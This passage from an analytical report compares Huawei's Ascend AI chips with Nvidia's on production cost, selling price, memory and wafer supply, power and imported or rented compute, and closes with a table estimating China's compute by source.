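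The second doubles the wafer price and quadruples the memory price. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes, and SemiAnalysis notes that each further step adds cost and risk. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Chinese chipmakers buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on the grey market typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

| Production cost per chip | Nvidia B200 | Ascend 950DT, parts at Nvidia's prices | Ascend 950DT, dearer wafers and memory |
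|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $900 | $500 | $1,100 |
| Memory | $2,900 | $2,200 | $8,600 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Loss from failed packages | $1,000 | $700 | $2,400 |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $6,400 | $5,000 | $13,700 |
| Total per H100e | $2,800 | $9,900 | $27,100 |

The totals could easily be off by half. They assume the full 144 gigabytes of memory, whereas Epoch AI expects the first 950DTs to have 96. They also leave out the cost of having money tied up in unfinished chips. Huawei's money is tied up for much longer because an Ascend takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished chip, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

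Even if Huawei paid Nvidia's prices for parts, the 950DT would cost about 3.5 times as much per H100e as the B200, because it has three quarters as much memory but does less than a quarter of the arithmetic. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated a smaller gap for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910C chips. It noted that the system needed about twice the wafer area and memory area of Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance, which might mean twice the manufacturing cost. It expected the gap to grow once Huawei had to rely on SMIC and CXMT.

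Nvidia's margin is large enough that even a producer this inefficient could compete on price. American buyers pay about $17,600 per H100e for a B300. If the Chinese government could buy 950DTs at the lower production cost of $9,900 per H100e, excluding design costs, it would get nearly twice as much arithmetic per dollar as an American company paying the market price. At the higher production cost, it would get about two thirds as much as the American company. Most of the difference between the two production costs comes from the price of memory. That price may fall, since TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relays a report that CXMT has begun small-scale production of a newer generation of HBM and plans a large expansion in 2027.

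### What buyers actually pay

Epoch AI's own comparison uses selling prices. The B300 sells for roughly $40,000 and performs 13.5 petaFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second). The 950DT performs 2 petaFLOP/s, and Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 because there was no authoritative figure.

B300: 13,500 teraFLOP/s ÷ $40,000 ≈ 0.34 per dollar

950DT: 2,000 teraFLOP/s ÷ $20,000 = 0.10 per dollar

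Nvidia therefore offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per dollar, so the Ascend would be no worse value for the many inference jobs limited by memory bandwidth.

The result depends on using 4-bit arithmetic, which the B300 performs three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, December 2025) found no sign that leading companies were training large models in a way that benefited from 4-bit speed. In 8-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's advantage at Epoch AI's prices is a factor of 2.25.

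The comparison depends even more on the assumed price. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips gives an average of $8,000 per chip. If a 950DT cost $8,000, Nvidia's advantage in 4-bit computing power per dollar would shrink from 3.4 to 1.35 times, and Huawei would offer 2.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia.

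The $8,000 figure is an average over very different products, and only about a fifth of them are 950DTs. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is 750,000 of the cheaper 950PR, 430,000 of the older 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) gave the 950PR's price in March as 50,000 to 70,000 yuan, or about $7,500 to $10,400, which fits the average well. At the prices Reuters gives for the start of the year, the 950PRs and 910Cs alone would bring in about $12.5 billion, which would leave none of the forecast revenue for the 950DT. Huawei based its forecast on orders it had already received, and it also installs chips in its own data centres, so the revenue and the chip count probably don't cover the same chips.

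Direct price reports are more useful. Reuters reported that Huawei had raised its indicated price for the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) by September, up 20% to 50% in two months. The following table compares the reported prices at the exchange rate Reuters used.

| Chip and date of price | Price | Price per H100e | Bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | $17,600 | 0.20 |
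| Ascend 910C, start of 2026 | $13,400 | $17,700 | 0.24 |
| Ascend 910C, September | $16,400 | $21,600 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950PR, start of 2026 | $8,900 | $17,700 | 0.18 |
| Ascend 950PR, September | $11,900 | $23,600 | 0.13 |
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | $39,600 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT, September | $37,300 | $73,700 | 0.11 |

At the September price, the 950DT no longer matches Nvidia on bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia offers almost twice as much bandwidth and 6.3 times as much 4-bit arithmetic for the same money. The 910C and 950PR compare much better with Nvidia. They cost about the same per H100e as the B300 in January, and were still within about a third of its cost in September.

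Scarcity must explain part of the 950DT's high price. It has the same logic die as the 950PR but costs about $25,000 more. Even at four times what Nvidia pays, memory would account for only about $8,600 of that difference. Some of the rest may be memory bought at still higher prices, and some is likely Huawei charging what desperate customers will pay. A scarcity price is a poor unit cost for the production equation. Prices from early 2026 are a better guide, though some of the 910C's value comes from stockpiled foreign parts that Huawei can't replace.

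The reported prices conflict with some earlier estimates. IFP found that Nvidia's H200, the best chip of the generation before Blackwell, provided 70% as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300 and 16% more than the 910C. By those ratios, the B300 provided about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 910C. If a B300 cost $40,000, a 910C would therefore have cost about $22,000, far more than the $13,400 Reuters reported. Some published prices may cover networking and other equipment as well as the card. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for instance, sells for about $8 million, or almost $21,000 for each of its chips.

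### Adding the building and the electricity

The CloudMatrix price comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, which estimates what a 400-megawatt data centre would cost to build and run for three years in each country. The article assumes Nvidia GB200 racks for the American site and either CloudMatrix systems or Nvidia H200 servers for the Chinese one.

| Three-year cost | US, GB200 | China, CloudMatrix 384 | China, H200 |
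|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Usable compute (petaFLOP/s) | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Usable compute per $1 million | 24 | 18 | 14 |

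The Chinese site with Huawei hardware costs a third less than the American one but delivers about half the compute, so the American site gets about 30% more compute per dollar. The Chinese site delivers less because a Huawei CloudMatrix draws about 600 kilowatts and an Nvidia rack draws 145, so the same site can power 520 CloudMatrix systems or 2,154 Nvidia racks.

By ChinaTalk's figures, the H200 site in China would get 14 petaFLOP/s per million dollars, compared with 24 for the American site. Even at the lowest H200 server price in ChinaTalk's range, the Chinese site would get only about 18. These figures don't support ChinaTalk's conclusion that the H200 would give China similar compute per dollar to the United States. IFP estimates that a training cluster built from H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s, which is between the two gaps implied by ChinaTalk's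 figures.

ChinaTalk's calculation has two limitations. It estimates usable compute by multiplying memory bandwidth by a constant, so it effectively ranks the systems by bandwidth, the measure on which Huawei does best. Its hardware cost also looks low. One reader commented that the American total is equivalent to $26 billion per gigawatt, while Huang usually cites $40 billion to $60 billion.

Electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost in either country, given the chips each uses. ChinaTalk assumes 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 in the United States, and Fortune (2026) reports prices as low as 5 cents in western provinces such as Ningxia and Gansu. These price differences matter less than chip efficiency. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt as Huawei's Horinger campus, so the Chinese site would need power at about 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour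 to match the American electricity cost per unit of compute.

A megawatt of data centre costs about $6 million to build in China, compared with $10 million in the United States. But at the efficiency of those two sites, construction costs more per H100e in China, at about $12,500 compared with $8,500 in the United States.

Adding these figures to the chip prices gives a rough unit cost over three years, excluding servers, networking and staff. The electricity costs are based on ChinaTalk's figure of 60% average use.

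United States, B300: $17,600 + $8,500 + $1,200 = $27,300 per H100e

China, 910C in September: $21,600 + $12,500 + $2,000 = $36,100 per H100e

China's full cost is about 32% higher at those prices. At the 910C's price from the start of the year, the difference is 18%. Cheap labor and electricity reduce China's disadvantage but don't remove it.

China's main advantage in energy may be speed. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models data centre finances and finds that getting a site running quickly matters more than energy costs or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. By comparison, the gap between ChinaTalk's two electricity bills is about $60 million over three years for a site that size. A developer would therefore lose far more by waiting a year for a grid connection in Virginia than it would save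 on power by building in Ningxia.

### Software and the premium from sanctions

Comparing these unit costs assumes that chips reach the same share of their rated speed in both countries. Poor software lowers that share, which raises the real cost because a buyer needs more chips to finish the same job. If Nvidia's customers got 40% of rated speed and Huawei's got 30%, the 32% cost difference would become 76%. The 40% and 30% are illustrative, since measured figures for large Ascend clusters are scarce.

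Software can greatly affect the output of identical chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which each chip in an Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (word fragments) a second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. It also describes DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Inference has gone better. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it within hours, according to Tom's Hardware. Heavier use should expose faults for Huawei to fix, so the part of the cost that depends on software could fall without any improvement in the chips.

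The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that sanctions made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies than it would otherwise have been. Without sanctions, Chinese companies could install B300s, with Nvidia's efficiency, in Chinese buildings at about $6 million a megawatt. The full cost would then be about $23,500 per H100e, lower than in the United States. At its September price, the 910C has a full cost 54% higher than this, and at its price at the start of the year, 37% higher. The 60% estimate is therefore plausible for the 910C, but too low for the 950DT at its September price.

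Such a premium has not always appeared in rental prices. In 2024, GZERO Media, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, compared with about $10 in the United States. The US had already banned sales of the A100 to China. Rental prices depend on local demand and on what the owner paid for the chips, and a low price for an old chip is weak evidence of what adding a million new ones would cost.

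## Limits on chip output that money does not quickly lift

At early 2026 prices, $100 billion would buy about 5.6 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce only 0.88 million in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. American companies are short of chips too, but Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100e this year. New factories take years to build in either country, and China also can't buy some of the machines that go into them.

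### Lithography machines and wafers

SMIC has to make chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Epoch AI expects it to reach at most the density of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade, and does not expect China to have advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030. TSMC plans to reach 1.6 nanometres by 2028 and 1.4 by 2029, which would keep its transistor density at about twice SMIC's.

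SMIC can still add wafers of the kind it already makes. In 2025, SemiAnalysis noted that China could still buy the NXT:1980, a deep ultraviolet machine from ASML that can make 7-nanometre chips. Chinese companies had also stockpiled equipment. Japan and the Netherlands often followed new US controls six months later or not at all, which gave Chinese buyers time to order years' worth of tools. That access may narrow if Congress passes the MATCH Act, a bill that would press both countries to tighten their rules, according to the Chinese-language 世界新聞網's *美收緊晶片出口管制 摩根大通估中產AI晶片2028自供率8成*.

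Estimates of China's advanced wafer capacity differ several-fold. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Morgan Stanley's figures, reported in VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*, are 8,000 a month in 2025, 20,000 in 2027, 42,000 in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030. Morgan Stanley's estimates also cover a wider range of processes, so the gap would be even larger if both covered the same ones.

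Either estimate would cover Huawei's own needs in 2026. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950. At a 45% yield, 64 of them work, enough for 32 chips, and if a fifth of those fail in packaging, about 26 remain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year:

1,070,000 ÷ 26 ≈ 41,000 wafers a year, or about 3,400 a month

That is less than half of Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025 and about 6% of SemiAnalysis's for 2026.

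Huawei has to share those wafers, though. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, say this capacity constrains China more immediately than chip design does. No other Chinese foundry can mass-produce 7-nanometre logic, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage in 2027 that could last until the middle or end of 2028. The utilisation rate, price rise and expected shortage all concern SMIC's whole business, much of which is older and simpler chips, so they don't show how many 7-nanometre wafers it can make.

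### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, according to CNAS. China's CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of revenue, but SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sold almost all the HBM.

CXMT can convert some of its existing lines to HBM, which is quicker than building a factory. SemiAnalysis expects the capacity it devotes to HBM to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

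Many of those wafers will be wasted at first. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, only 20% to 30% of CXMT's newest HBM works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT would need roughly two to four times as many wafers as SK Hynix to produce the same amount. In tests, its HBM3E also performed more like the previous generation. CXMT decided to start production anyway because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was selling chips with its own brand of HBM without saying who made it.

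Imported memory has sustained Huawei's chip production until now. Chinese buyers acquired 13 million foreign memory stacks before the US ban took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the ban's announcement and its enforcement, according to SemiAnalysis. As that stockpile runs down, the shortage is affecting the whole Chinese chip industry. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30% in two months, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

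### Packaging

Packaging is the step where China is least constrained. Three Chinese companies, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI finds that much of the equipment for newer packaging methods falls outside export controls.

According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei wants to make its chips seven times as powerful over two generations, but SMIC's next process should add only about 20% to transistor density. Most of Huawei's gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package and from designs that do more low-precision arithmetic.

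In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and does not expect to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. Stacking is harder with large dies. At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes for a Huawei phone chip, about half of two-die stacks would work, but only about 1% would if the dies were as large as Nvidia's. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, using much denser dies than Huawei's.

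TSMC spent about three years expanding capacity for CoWoS, its chip-packaging process, to ease the 2023 shortage, and supply is still somewhat tight. According to CNAS, a lack of CoWoS capacity reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 model of Huawei's production starts from memory supply because it assumes memory will remain the tightest limit through 2028. For 2026, it adds up every source of memory Huawei could use and matches each to a chip. The last column below shows the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed.

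| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, which Epoch AI calculates as 0.88 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia's is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much compute, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

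Epoch AI estimates the stockpile by subtracting the stacks Huawei used from those it received. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei's chips had used about 7.6 million, including those lost to failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million, at eight stacks per chip and an 80% success rate in packaging, would make 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 more because Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025. It inferred the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls that estimate highly speculative.

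The total for 2026 fits other evidence reasonably well. 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國算力大爆發 國產AI晶片市占2028年上看88％* reports that the research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first half of the year. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 more in the second half to reach 1.5 million, which is possible if its newer chips arrive on time. The research firm Bernstein expects about 6.7 million Nvidia chips to be installed this year, according to 鉅亨網's *Bernstein逆勢看多AI*, which would make Huawei's share slightly smaller.

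Comparing Nvidia with Huawei also understates the American lead. Nvidia's total leaves out custom chips such as Google's, which Bernstein expects to make up about 45% of the AI chips that use TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2026. Huawei's total leaves out other Chinese designers, but their output is far smaller.

### What Chinese memory alone could support

More than a third of the compute in the table depends on foreign stacks that will soon be gone. Epoch AI therefore also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

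chips = usable HBM available to Huawei ÷ HBM per chip

compute = chips × H100e per chip

For the first line, the model applies a yield to SemiAnalysis's forecast of CXMT's wafer output. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, with the share falling because rival designers will want more. It also assumes XMC adds a tenth as much memory as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. Epoch AI treats the wafer forecasts as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these timing adjustments reduce Huawei's estimated output for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

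The calculation for Nvidia is the same, using 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in the next two years. Dividing Nvidia's result by Huawei's gives the gap in compute, which Epoch AI splits into two factors.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute (the product of the two) | about 200 times | about 100 times |
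| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026, Huawei's disadvantage is mostly a lack of memory. By 2028, CXMT's expansion has removed much of that shortage, but Nvidia gets far more computing power from each gigabyte than Huawei does. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows to just under 1 million H100e, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million.

Nvidia's total for 2028 depends heavily on how much memory it puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but early reports gave 1 terabyte and later ones as little as 192 gigabytes. With a terabyte in each chip, the same memory supply would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and the gap would shrink to a factor of about 25. Even in Epoch AI's most extreme cases, the gap stays above a factor of 20.

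The 1% figure is too low as a forecast of Huawei's total output because it leaves out chips with slower, non-HBM memory, which in 2026 provide three times as much compute as the chips with Chinese HBM. But if wafers or packaging limit production more than memory does, Huawei could not make even the HBM chips in the model.

Epoch AI tests two scenarios in which Huawei produces more. In one, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, which would raise its output to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers the scenario implausible.

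The other case assumes very fast growth in Chinese memory. By the end of 2030, China would process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some estimates put total Chinese DRAM capacity at only 1.4 million wafers a month by then. In this case, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, about a seventh of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

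That calculation needed specifications for the Ascend 980. Epoch AI had none, so it assumed 384 gigabytes of memory and 16 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. DonanımHaber's *Huawei'nin hedefinde Nvidia'nın çip imparatorluğu var* lists the same memory and a much higher 4-bit speed of 28 petaFLOP/s. But the 8-bit speed determines the H100e rating, and the article lists that as 7.2 petaFLOP/s. If Epoch AI's assumption implied an 8-bit speed of 8 petaFLOP/s, the usual half of the 4-bit speed, the new figure would lower its range slightly, to about 11 to 16 million H100e.

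On Morgan Stanley's figures, the optimistic case for memory would probably also run into a shortage of logic dies. Its 12 to 18 million H100e would require 3 to 4.5 million chips at about 4 H100e each. A 980 would do 7.2 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a 950. If transistors were 20% denser and the rest of the gain came from extra silicon, each chip would need about 12 dies of the 950's size, for a total of 36 to 54 million working dies. Morgan Stanley forecasts 50,000 wafers a month in 2030 at a yield of about 50%, which would provide only about 43 million dies for all Chinese designers combined. Better chip design would reduce the number needed.

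### More hopeful forecasts of Chinese output

By contrast, Bernstein projects that Chinese chip supply will grow from $39 billion in 2027 to $91 billion in 2028, according to Aigazine, slightly more than the $88 billion that Chinese customers would want to spend. Zuhair explains in *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* that the projection relies on Huawei building its own factories and on the industry overcoming its shortage of HBM.

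Two banks are more cautious. JPMorgan expects China to make 2 million AI chips in 2026, 3 million in 2027 and 5 million in 2028, when output would meet about 80% of demand, according to 世界新聞網. UBS expects 3.7 million in 2027 and 5.5 million in 2028, but says limited supplies of HBM and advanced wafers would still keep output 20% to 30% below demand.

The conversion below puts these forecasts in H100e to make them easier to compare. It treats every Chinese chip in 2028 as an Ascend 960, or about 1 H100e, and converts Bernstein's sales forecast at the early 2026 price of $17,700 per H100e.

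| Forecast for 2028 | What it counts | Original figure | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | just under 1 million H100e | 1 million |
| JPMorgan | All Chinese AI chips | 5 million chips | 5 million |
| UBS | All Chinese AI chips | 5.5 million chips | 5.5 million |
| Bernstein | All Chinese AI chip sales | $91 billion | 5 million |

The optimistic forecasts each equal about 5% of the nearly 100 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Bernstein's figure would double if the price per H100e halved, and the banks' figures would fall if many of the chips were weaker than the 960. But even if China had more chips than its companies wanted to buy, it could still be far behind the United States in compute, because American buyers want so many more.

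Counting other companies explains only part of the difference between 1 million and 5 million. In Epoch AI's model, all of China's HBM would support about 1.5 million H100e in 2028 if other designers used it as efficiently as Huawei. The rest would have to come from chips with slower memory, smuggled HBM, or a much faster expansion at CXMT. Analysts also disagree about the starting point. Chinese companies shipped about 1.64 million AI chips in 2025, half of them Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If all 1.64 million grew at that rate, the total would be about 3 million, a million more than JPMorgan expects.

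In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that memory would limit Huawei's chip output more than wafers would. Even assuming deliberately low yields at SMIC, it calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. The lower estimate is close to Epoch AI's current estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. But SemiAnalysis also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei has since built a chip that uses slower memory, and that chip makes up half of its expected output.

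*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes a number of chips without addressing whether memory supply would limit it. In its aggressive case, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2027 figure is higher than UBS's forecast for all Chinese companies, yet Huawei's compute still falls from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

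### Huawei's faster roadmap and larger clusters

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The chip does twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as the 950DT, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as Epoch AI expects in the first 950DTs.

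950DT: 0.51 H100e ÷ 96 gigabytes ≈ 5.3 H100e per terabyte

960DT: 1.01 H100e ÷ 288 gigabytes ≈ 3.5 H100e per terabyte

As long as memory limits production, switching early to the better chip would reduce the total compute Huawei gets from the same amount of memory by about a third. The 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, has only 192 gigabytes of memory and a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. That suggests Huawei may use cheaper memory again, although Epoch AI sees no such plan in the company's roadmap.

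Large clusters don't get around the shortage either. Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster would perform 524 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Converge Digest. That would take about 524,000 Ascend 950DT chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 in all of 2026. The cluster's building block, the SuperPoD, can in principle connect 8,192 chips, but the one Huawei displayed in July had 1,024. Huawei says more than 1,000 Ascend systems of various kinds are in use, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*. But it admits that it cannot make enough chips to satisfy Chinese customers.

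### The American shortage

American companies can buy from the world's best chip factories, but those factories are full, so manufacturing capacity limits them more than money does. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to CNAS. Yet Google reportedly missed its chip production targets because it had not secured enough manufacturing capacity.

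TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year. Customers have booked all of its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. They have also booked all the capacity of a planned factory in Arizona on which construction had not begun. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said supply would not meet demand until 2027.

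Memory output could take longer to expand. AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, so, as with logic wafers, it can divert little more supply from other industries. Memory makers used to raise output by fitting more bits on each wafer, but that progress has stalled over the past decade. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip, according to Epoch AI.

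Higher spending now should ease the American shortage by producing many more chips in two to four years, because TSMC and the Korean memory makers can buy every machine they need. In China, SMIC could spend just as much and still be unable to match TSMC's density.

### Electric power

Power still limits American companies. Microsoft named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI said early in 2026 that its limit had moved from power to chips. Wei said his customers had told him to solve the chip shortage first.

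Electricity limits China less than the United States, because China generates far more of it and has far fewer new chips to power. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, about 480 H100e per megawatt, Huawei's 2026 output would need about 1.8 gigawatts. Nvidia's worldwide output would need nearly 20 gigawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2, or somewhat less because its newest chips are more efficient. Huawei's output would need more than that only in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, which would take 25 to 38 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency. Chinese chips should be more efficient by then, so they would probably need less power.

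Power is therefore likely to become the main limit first in the United States, once chip production catches up with demand. That could happen as early as 2027 if Wei is right about logic chips and if memory makers expand faster than SK Hynix expects. If the memory shortage lasts until 2030, chips may remain the tighter limit for the rest of the decade. American companies can also put some of their chips in allied countries that have spare power, but CNAS warns that restricting such exports could make the supply of powered data centres the main limit again. A company that doubts it can get enough electricity will also order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories.

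## Chips that China buys, smuggles or rents from abroad

A Chinese company that can't get enough Ascend chips can buy the Nvidia models that the US allows, buy smuggled Nvidia chips, or rent servers that use Nvidia chips in another country. It then pays Nvidia's price plus a premium, but the output of Chinese factories no longer limits it. By early 2026 these channels had supplied China with about twice as much compute as its own chip designers had.

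### What foreign compute costs a Chinese buyer

A Chinese company with an extra $10 billion to spend in September 2026 could have bought more Ascends only by taking them from other Chinese buyers, because Huawei was already selling every chip it could make. Renting Nvidia servers with the money, at about $35,000 per H100e, would have added about 285,000 H100e to the compute available to Chinese companies, equal to a third of Huawei's output for the year.

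That rental price comes from a December 2025 deal. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, each equivalent to about 2.27 H100s.

$1.2 billion ÷ (15,000 × 2.27) ≈ $35,000 per H100e

Price data for the other channels is just as patchy. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would cost more than $2.5 billion. CNAS (2025) describes a $120 million order for smuggled servers containing 2,400 H100s. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China in about three months of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts that to about 44,000 H100e. No large legal sale has set a price for the H200,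 so the first row below uses IFP's estimate that the H200 offers 70% as much arithmetic per dollar as the B300, and adds the 25% US tariff.

| Channel | What the price covers | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200, 2026 | Chip and tariff | $31,000 |
| Smuggled H100, 2024 | Chip in a server | $50,000 |
| Smuggled chips, mostly B200s, 2025 | Chip, perhaps in a server | $23,000 |
| Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia | Chip and data centre equipment | $31,000 |
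| Rented B200, Japan | Use of the chip, building and power until the lease ends | $35,000 |

An American company pays about $17,600 per H100e for a B300, or $27,300 with the building and three years of electricity. Huawei's older chip, the 910C, costs $36,100 on the same basis in China. Renting abroad therefore costs a Chinese company about as much as running the 910C at home, and the purchase price alone of Huawei's newest chip is twice as high. A company that rents loses the compute when the lease ends. However, Carnegie says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, which is longer than most AI chips stay useful for training leading models.

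### China's compute by source

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's compute that used different methods. The first, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the chips from each source. Its figures for legal imports and Chinese chips come mostly from Epoch AI's data and company reports. Records of smuggled and rented chips are poor, so the author, Aqib Zakaria, gave each uncertain input a plausible range and ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges many thousands of times.

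| Source | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

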